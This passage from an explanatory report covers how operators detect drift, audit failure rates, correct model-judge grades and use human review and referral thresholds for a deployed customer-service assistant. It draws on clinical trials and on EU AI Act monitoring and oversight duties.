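If the two months are alike, the classifier will be right about half the time and will score above 52.6% by chance in only about one test in 20. A higher score is evidence that the distribution has changed. The classifier is scored on held-out messages because a flexible classifier can memorise its training messages and score well on those even when the months are identical.

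The score also indicates the size of the change. Suppose 10% of this month's messages are about a new insurance product that nobody mentioned last month, and the rest are unchanged. A perfect classifier recognises the insurance messages but cannot tell which month the others came from. If it assigns all the others to last month, it gets 100% of last month's messages right and 10% of this month's, or 55% overall. In general, the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the share of one month's distribution that would have to move to match the other's. A new topic that makes up 1% of messages raises the best possible accuracy to only 50.5%, so a test of this size would usually miss it.

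Tests for drift are older than today's chatbots. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared ways of detecting shifts in data. Some measures don't require training a classifier, such as the MAUVE score that Seegmiller and Preum used on users' prompts.

Many of the changes a classifier finds are harmless. For example, customers write "Merry Christmas", mention a newly released phone, or use an app that now adds a signature to every message. Larger samples make this worse because they make smaller differences statistically significant. With 100,000 held-out messages, an accuracy of 50.3% would raise an alarm. Someone still has to read the messages that the classifier most confidently assigns to this month and decide whether the assistant can handle them.

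The test also misses the refund error completely, because customers' messages have not changed.

### Monitoring every message

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate gives one false alarm every 20 months on average if run monthly, but one every 20 days if run daily. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for continuous use and intended to avoid choosing in advance what to look for. A monitor aimed at one expected change can miss others, while one that looks for any change tends to be slow.

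Their method treats monitoring as a series of bets. The operator first sets aside a small calibration set of texts from before any change. Before each new text arrives, the program uses the texts received so far to guess what has changed, and trains a classifier to give higher scores to texts that fit the guess. The return r on the next bet is the new text's score minus the calibration set's average score. The program then updates a running total M:

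new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λr),

where λ is the size of the bet. Suppose M is 20 and λ is 0.5. If the new text scores 0.8 and the calibration set averages 0.3, r is 0.5 and M rises to 21 × 1.25 = 26.25. If the new text scores only 0.1, r is −0.2 and M falls to 21 × 0.9 = 18.9.

When nothing has changed, new texts score no higher on average than the calibration set. The bets then have no expected gain, so on average M grows only by the 1 added at each step. The operator chooses a threshold, and the program raises an alarm when M reaches it. With a threshold of 1,000, the program will process at least 1,000 texts on average before a false alarm. A company that receives 1,000 messages a day would need a threshold of about 30,000 to limit false alarms to one a month. The mathematical guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large, but 30 texts were enough in the experiments.

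Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, photographs of birds and clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe. They raised the share of reviews that mentioned a restaurant's ambiance from 52% to 88%, and monitors that adapted to the data found the change faster than fixed ones. The fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the text, and the model soon proposed one about whether a review mentioned ambiance. This monitor found the change sooner than even a fixed one that the researchers had set up to look for ambiance from the start, because the sample texts they wrote to describe the change represented it poorly.

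The scribe data came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, and covered the 60 days before and after a known model update. The monitors tracked the drafts and the clinicians' edits rather than user requests. The adaptive monitors again detected the change faster, and the one that proposed questions showed that clinicians less often needed to restructure notes or delete irrelevant material after the update. Many of the rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes, so an alarm would have been correct even though the change did not need to be reversed.

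This is useful evidence from a real service, but the researchers knew when the update happened and built their test streams around it. They did not measure how many alarms the method would raise in a year of ordinary use, or how many would be worth investigating.

### Changes in the replies

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a monitor for language models that choose from a list of options. It measures how far each input is from a pool of earlier inputs and compares the mix of options chosen in a window of 50 decisions with the usual mix. Simulations set the alarm levels so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise an alarm.

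The billing company could apply the same idea to the causes its assistant gives for high bills. If the assistant normally cites roaming charges in 5 of every 50 replies and now does so in 15, the monitor should raise an alarm. The assistant may have developed a fault, or more customers may be abroad, for example in August.

Rerunning a fixed set of prompts helps distinguish these explanations. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends storing the distribution of responses to each condition and measuring how far later responses depart from it. Fixed prompts can also reveal changes that a supplier has not announced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of model APIs.

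### Why messages and replies don't reveal accuracy

Two phone companies with identical customers and assistants could receive the same messages and send the same replies, including "You have 60 days to claim a refund." If one company cut the period to 30 days last week, that reply is now wrong there but still correct at the other. Any program that has only the messages and replies must give both companies the same accuracy estimate, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

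The company can estimate the assistant's accuracy only by adding an assumption. If the assistant's success rate on each kind of request has stayed the same, the company can reweight its old graded results to match the new mix. If the model's confidence is still well calibrated, its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. The refund cut breaks both assumptions, because the old grades counted "60 days" as correct and nothing about the cut would lower the model's confidence. The company needs recent conversations with reliable grades to check either assumption.

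### How many conversations to audit

A random audit provides those grades. Staff draw recent conversations by lot, look up the right answers and record the failures. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of graded conversations it needs in each period is

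n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If each conversation takes five minutes to grade, one audit takes 95 hours.

Operators need far fewer conversations to detect larger changes. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes about 135 conversations per period, while detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800. If earlier audits have established the 2% rate precisely, a company needs only about 480 new conversations to detect a rise to 4%.

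When the company knows that something has changed, it can check the conversations that the change affects. On the day it shortens the refund period, for example, it can read ten refund conversations and immediately see if the system is still quoting the old deadline. It needs random audits only to catch changes that nobody has thought to check.

Grading only suspicious conversations biases the measured failure rate. Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed use a model judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, and have it score its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

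An invented example shows why the random part matters. Of 10,000 conversations, the judge marks 1,000 as low-confidence, and experts find 100 failures among them. They also grade 450 of the other 9,000 and find nine failures, or 2%. This implies about 180 failures among all the high-confidence conversations, more than the experts found in the suspicious group. The overall failure rate is

(100 + 180) / 10,000 = 2.8%.

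A company that reviewed only the suspicious conversations would know about 100 failures and have no estimate of the other 180.

### Correcting a model judge

A model judge can grade every conversation at little cost, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If 4% of answers are failures, it flags

0.80 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 3.2% + 4.8% = 8%

of all answers. The apparent failure rate is twice the true one, and most of the flagged answers are good.

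A correction published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 recovers the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form:

failure rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

In the example, this is (8% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 4%.

The correction does not restore the information lost through the judge's errors. If the true failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the flag rate rises only from 6.5% to 8%. To detect that rise with the same certainty as before, the company needs about 4,700 conversations per period graded by the judge, compared with 1,140 graded by people. Using the judge may still be worthwhile, since it can grade them overnight.

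To learn the judge's error rates, the company compares the judge's verdicts with people's on a calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4, which had to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 different ones. Its rate on similar pairs was therefore 87%, but with only 70 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 93%. An estimate corrected for the judge's errors should include this uncertainty, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that does.

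A weak judge makes the correction unstable. If a judge catches 15% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers, the formula divides by the difference, 0.10, so a sampling error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

The correction also fails when the judge's error rates drift. Suppose the true failure rate rises from 4% to 6%, but many of the new failures are of a kind the judge doesn't recognise, so it now catches only 50% of all failures. It flags

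0.50 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 7.7%

of answers. With the old error rates, the formula gives (7.7% − 5%) / 75% = 3.6%, so the service appears to have improved while its failure rate has risen by half. This could easily happen after a policy change, because a judge that has the old refund policy will approve the old deadline. A supplier's update to the judge model could have a similar effect, in either direction.

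In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automatic quality check with human reviews of test conversations with their company's food and drink ordering agent. The check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found in one batch. In a batch of 100 conversations, it reported no failures, while people confirmed 23 defects. Operators can't correct a flag rate of zero to account for missed failures, because it would be zero whether the agent failed in 2% of conversations or in 40%.

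The model judge behind the check had flagged many of the problems. It wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described problems with the customer's cart or order confirmation. But it could score only the agent's grasp of the customer's intent, its brand voice and its personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The automatic check ignored these scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

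This was mainly a design fault at one small company, so it is poor evidence of how often model judges miss errors. But it shows that a dashboard can report no failures for months because nobody connected it to the signal that would have revealed them. Testing the check on a few conversations with known failures would have exposed the fault in an afternoon.

### Combining a judge with human grades

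A small human sample from the current month protects against a drifting judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method called PPI++, which uses the judge's many labels to make a small human sample more precise:

estimate = h + λ(J − j).

Here h is the failure rate that people find in the small sample, j is the judge's flag rate on that sample, and J is its flag rate on a much larger set. The weight λ controls how much the judge's labels influence the result.

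Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 conversations. People grade another 500 from the same month and find a failure rate of 5%, while the judge flags 9.2% of those 500. The small sample apparently contained slightly more bad conversations than usual, so the method lowers the human figure. With λ = 0.4, the estimate is

5% + 0.4 × (8% − 9.2%) ≈ 4.5%.

If the judge becomes too strict, J and j rise together and their difference stays near zero on average. The judge's drift makes the result less precise but does not bias it, provided people grade a fresh random sample each time. The Rogan–Gladen correction lets a company reuse an old calibration set, which is cheaper but depends on the judge's error rates staying the same.

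A judge like this one improves precision only modestly. At a failure rate of 4%, the 500 human grades combined with the judge's grades give about the same precision as 700 human grades alone. The company still needs people to grade hundreds of conversations, but a better judge would reduce the number further.

### Complaints and ratings

Complaints cost the company nothing to collect, but they are a biased sample of its failures. Suppose 400 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and customers notice half of these errors and complain about one in ten of those they notice. That gives 20 complaints. If another 48 customers complain about correct answers, perhaps because they dislike a legitimate charge, fewer than a third of the 68 complaints concern real errors. If the number of unnoticed errors doubles, the number of complaints stays the same.

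Ratings have a similar problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, quotes an expert who warned that people are likely to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Other customers may not know they can report a problem, or may find it too much trouble. A larger complaint button can raise the number of reports even if the assistant has not changed.

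Pan, Hong and Xie advise using incident reports to classify the causes of failure, but not to calculate failure rates without records of how much people used the system. For the billing company, one complaint about a refund deadline is a good reason to check every recent answer about refunds. But a rise from five complaints last month to ten this month is weak evidence that the assistant has become worse, because people may also have used it more.

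### Releasing a change to a few customers first

Some changes come from the company itself, and it can limit the damage from these with a canary release, which gives the new version to a random 5% of customers and keeps the rest on the old one. The company compares the two versions, then either raises the share in steps or, if the new version does worse, returns everyone to the old one. It should assign versions by customer rather than by message, so that nobody switches versions in the middle of a dispute.

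Suppose the company handles 20,000 conversations a month and the new version fails 10% of the time instead of 2%. A full release would cause 1,600 extra failures that month, while releasing it to 5% of conversations would cause 80. Auditing about 135 conversations from each version would probably reveal the difference. A version that fails 4% of the time is harder to catch, because the audit would need about 1,140 conversations from each version and the new one receives only 1,000 in the month. The company would have to run the 5% release for longer or give the new version a larger share of conversations to be confident.

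Comparing two versions in the same month, rather than one month with the next, helps avoid mistaking a change in the cases for a change in the system. If a price rise brings in more difficult disputes, both versions receive them. But the comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share, such as an outdated refund policy in the document store. It can also miss outcomes that arrive after it ends.

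Many of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed release first to their own employees, who can spot errors more easily and suffer less from them. Employees accounted for 52% of the main user groups in the survey. This is a sensible precaution, but staff who know the company's tariffs will ask clearer questions than customers. One team kept old models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break the agent's workflow, and this also gave the team a fallback.

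### What operators do and find difficult

People still do much of the checking. Pan and colleagues asked developers of deployed agents how they evaluate them. Of the 31 who answered, 74% used human review, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined methods, and every interviewed team with a model judge also had people review its work. The sample is small, and the data date from April to November 2025. The survey asked about evaluation in general, so these figures don't show how many teams audit a random sample after release.

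Teams in customer support, HR and regulatory compliance rely more on expert judgement because they rarely have quick automatic tests like those for code.

NIST held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues report that participants had trouble detecting drift and deciding how large a deviation should trigger action. Some asked whether anyone had measured performance at the start, which is necessary for judging later results against a baseline. Reliable answers to grade outputs against often arrived late, cost too much or did not exist. Logs were scattered across different parts of a system, and reading them could violate users' privacy. Participants also described cases where nobody had decided what to do when a monitor found an anomaly.

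The NIST report collects these difficulties but does not measure how common each one is. Several would remain even with a perfect statistical test. If the billing company's drift alarm goes to an inbox that nobody reads, or if the person who reads it lacks the authority to withdraw an update, earlier detection won't help customers.

### The EU's monitoring duty

The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Article 72, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must document how it does this, follow a written monitoring plan, and match the effort to the risks. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. An assistant that only explains phone bills would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that assesses people's creditworthiness generally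 would.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, gives a 12-month delay, to August 2028, for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as toys and lifts.

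The monitoring duty may already apply to some of these products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists Articles 72 and 73 as in force since 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems under Section A of Annex I. If so, providers would have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet bind them. The listing is also hard to reconcile with the structure of the Act, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements. Even so, providers of Section A systems can't safely assume that the delay covers monitoring.

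The Act leaves much of the method to providers, including how many conversations to audit and how often to recheck a model judge. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to stop prescribing a harmonised monitoring plan, according to a document from the Council of the EU. A document on IPEX, an information exchange for European parliaments, lists guidelines on monitoring as still in preparation.

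## Does human review catch the errors that remain?

The phone company can learn from an audit how often its billing assistant is wrong, but only after customers have received the wrong answers. It could instead have an employee read each reply and correct any errors before it goes out.

Suppose the assistant drafts 10,000 replies and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors lets 60 wrong replies reach customers. If the errors are plausible and keep recurring, like an outdated refund deadline, she may catch only 30% and let 140 through.

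She will also object to some correct replies, 490 of them if the rate is 5%, and some of her changes will make a right answer wrong. At two minutes per reply, she spends 333 hours on the batch. That is 2.4 hours per error caught if she catches 70% of the errors, and 5.6 hours if she catches 30%.

Reviewers in experiments have often caught far fewer than 70% of errors. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to edit AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

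Having the facts at hand helps reviewers, but they still miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found only about half of the omissions, even with the source document beside them.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. A billing reviewer who objected at the same rates would catch 88 of the 200 wrong replies and object to 980 correct ones, so only one objection in twelve would be justified. The experts rarely revised their own ratings, even when they doubted the model's.

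Review can use up much of the time that drafting saves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that New York University researchers found AI drafts cut doctors' response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds a message, but reviewing and editing may offset the gain. Seventeen doctors in Kyoto completed the pilot trial described in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*. Those who edited drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster than those who wrote from scratch, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The doctors editing drafts took longer on referral letters.

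### Automation bias and rare errors

A reviewer may have the current refund policy on her screen and still approve a draft that gives the old deadline. This is automation bias, the tendency of a person checking a machine to accept its output, even against other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Approving the old deadline is an error of commission, while failing to notice that the assistant ignored a customer's second question is an error of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

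Reviewers may also pay less attention when errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, the billing reviewer reads 49 good replies for every bad one and may start to skim. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites clinical summaries in which a language model invented something in 1.47% of cases and left something out in 3.45%. It argues that errors at such rates are rare enough to escape a person checking items one by one, but common enough to add up. It also describes a court case in which neither the lawyer who filed non-existent precedents nor the trial court that relied on them in its order caught the error. Reduced attention could explain this, but the lawyer may never have looked the cases up.

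Experiments with planted errors can't measure well how the rarity of errors affects reviewers, because they contain so many errors. In the study by Biro and colleagues, 22% of the drafts were faulty. If rarity does make people less careful, reviewers in ordinary work will catch an even smaller share of errors than the doctors in the study did.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations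 for three of the six cases.

Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right was 18 points lower among doctors with the flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the advice was optional, and that about 70% of each group used it.

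These averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors who saw them scored about 28 points lower on those cases than the other group. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show how the doctors would have done alone, and part of the gap may be the benefit that the other group got from correct recommendations.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors with similar training. All saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained significant errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average verdict of three models from other families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

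This is promising, but the trial tested the two additions together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves. Other models may recognise errors inserted by a person more easily than the errors language models tend to make. If so, the light could be green on the answers that most need checking.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

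In ordinary care, doctors may copy less. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors had the chatbot's help. Researchers trained a classifier to tell those doctors' notes from the others', and it did little better than chance. Doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but this test would probably miss a doctor who adopted one wrong diagnosis in a hundred.

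### When a team does worse than its better member

Adding a person can lower accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, the combination did best where people already outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content. Most of this evidence predates current language models.

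A small calculation shows how a reviewer can do harm. Suppose the billing assistant answers 98% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an employee answering from memory gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on

0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.6%

of questions. When they do, the assistant is wrong only 0.018/0.116 = 16% of the time. An employee who overrules it at every disagreement raises the error rate from 2% to 10%. If she looks up the answer at every disagreement instead, and always finds the right one, the only errors left are those that both of them make, which is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%. So she does most good by noticing which answers to look up, and much less by trusting her own judgement over the assistant's.

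More recent evidence on doctors is mixed in the same way. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with a language model beat clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis, although the effects varied and many of the studies had a high risk of bias. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points out that the teams did not reliably beat the clinician or the model working alone, whichever was better.

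*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the discouraging average in Vaccaro's analysis to too little attention to how people learn. The experiments by Jones and colleagues offer some support for this, since people became more resistant to a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers. A billing reviewer who never hears which of her approvals led to a complaint has little chance to improve.

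People can also err by discounting good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on one measure, but showing them its results did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave those results too little weight.

### Where checking has worked

Doctors who edited notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of the research. They did far better than the doctors who reviewed drafted messages, probably because errors were common and a misheard word often makes no sense, whereas a language model's errors read smoothly. A doctor also remembers what she said, while a billing reviewer has to reconstruct a customer's problem from the account. Editing was slow, though, taking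 clinicians 4.5 minutes per AI-drafted note in one simulation.

Another approach is to have the model check the person's work. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult that reads what a clinician enters in the patient's record and offers advice or raises an alert. In an earlier comparison of 39,849 visits, independent doctors found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

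In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients fared better. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The groups were spread unevenly over the 16 clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

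The tool did improve clinicians' work. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had AI, as were the odds for the treatment plan. Failures may have been too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit to patients, or better records and plans may do little for illnesses that mostly clear up anyway.

Automation bias doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since clinicians often failed to act fully on the tool's correct warnings. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284.

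Human review has worked better in breast cancer screening, though the software there analyses images and is not a language model. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published results from a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. This result is compatible with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which measured how radiologists do when the AI is wrong. The Swedish trial included the AI's errors at their natural rate, and the gains outweighed them. The software also had one narrow task on standardised images, and later diagnoses revealed many of the cancers that screening had missed. A billing assistant, by contrast, receives whatever customers write, and many of its errors are never discovered.

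### Choosing which cases reach a person

Few companies can afford to check every reply, so many let the system answer some requests alone and refer the rest to employees. The simplest rule is to send an answer only if the system's confidence in it meets a set threshold.

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 billing requests, of which the assistant would get 60 wrong if it answered them all.

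| Confidence threshold | Answered automatically | Wrong answers among these | Error rate | Referred to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 900 | 30 | 3.3% | 100 |
| 90% | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 98% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 500 |

A higher threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more work for staff, and each further error avoided takes more of their time. If an employee spends five minutes on each request and gets the first 100 referrals right, those referrals avoid 30 errors, at 17 minutes of work per error. Raising the threshold from 90% to 98% avoids 11 more errors, at more than two hours of work per error.

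All of this depends on the assistant being less confident when it is wrong, which the company has to check on its own requests. Referring 200 requests at random would avoid only about 12 of the 60 errors, compared with 44 in the table.

Now suppose the company sets the threshold at 90% and later shortens its refund period. The assistant still gives the old deadline, with the same confidence as before. It still answers 800 of every 1,000 requests itself, but its error rate on these rises from 2% to 6%, so 48 customers get a wrong answer instead of 16. Staff notice nothing, because the referral rate stays at 20% and the refund questions never reach them. Only an audit that includes automatic answers would find the fault.

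The threshold works better when a change makes the assistant less confident. If customers start asking about an unfamiliar tariff and the assistant refers 400 requests to staff instead of 200, the rule is working as intended. But staff then have twice as many requests to review, and they may make more mistakes if they hurry.

One threshold for every request also ignores how much harm an error does. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, d the probability that a reviewer corrects it, L the loss if she doesn't, and c the cost of the review. Leaving false alarms aside, a review is worthwhile if

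p × d × L > c.

Suppose a review costs £3 and the reviewer corrects 70% of errors. If a wrong answer costs £50, the company should refer a request when the probability of an error, p, exceeds 3/(0.7 × 50) = 8.6%. If a wrong answer costs £1,000, the cut-off is 0.43%. The company might therefore refer almost all questions about cancelling a contract and very few about payment dates. If an error recurs but looks plausible, and the reviewer corrects it only 30% of the time, the cut-off for a £50 loss rises to 20%, and the company would do better to correct the document behind the error.

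Rajpurkar proposes using the person's confidence as well. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and doctors would handle the rest, seeing its opinion only when they were unsure. In his team's work, AI advice helped most when the doctor was uncertain and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain.

### Judging first, planted errors and second reviewers

A person who has already seen the assistant's answer can no longer give an independent one. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which having people decide first reduced overreliance, but this doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing advice from an image-analysis program. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the program. These changes corrected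 a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The model has to answer independently too. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with either than with conventional resources. But when the model answered second, its answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues cite these percentages, which come from an unplanned analysis of 58 cases. A company should therefore probably hide the model's and the reviewer's answers from each other until both have answered.

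People who work independently of a model can still get the same cases wrong, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a model. Doctors diagnose a set of cases without the model, the model diagnoses the same cases, and experts decide who was right. In their invented example, only the doctor is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The doctor is therefore wrong in 9.5% of all cases, but in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong (1.5% out of 7.5%). If their errors were independent, these two rates would be the same.

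Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds, for example, 1.2 times the independent rate. This is sensible but requires a lot of data. They calculate that a pair with truly independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no published audit of this kind.

Judging first also takes longer, since the employee has to work out the answer herself. The billing company could shorten this step by having her look at the account and note the cause of the high bill in a few words before the draft appears.

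The company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known ones. It could add 50 wrong drafts to the review queue and make sure none reaches a customer. If reviewers catch 35, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a company that plants glaring mistakes will overestimate its reviewers' catch rate. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, but Biro and colleagues and *EduPanel* used it only to measure detection.

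If a second reviewer checks a random sample without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 14 errors in 1,000 replies, the second finds 12, and 8 of these errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 14 errors, or 57%. If she found the same share of all errors, the total is 12/0.57, or about 21. Together they found 18, so about three remain. The estimate fails when both reviewers overlook the same kind of error. If neither knows that the refund period has changed, both miss every wrong deadline, and the estimate of 21 leaves those errors out.

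### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

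These duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or a method for measuring one. The trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

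## Which limits keep an undetected error from doing serious damage?

Monitoring and human review only work if someone notices the error. A company can also restrict what the system can do, so an error nobody notices causes little damage. The billing assistant already has one such limit. It can't change anything in a customer's account, so it can't cancel her contract however badly it misunderstands her, but it can still tell her the wrong refund deadline.

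### A promise about a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the application.

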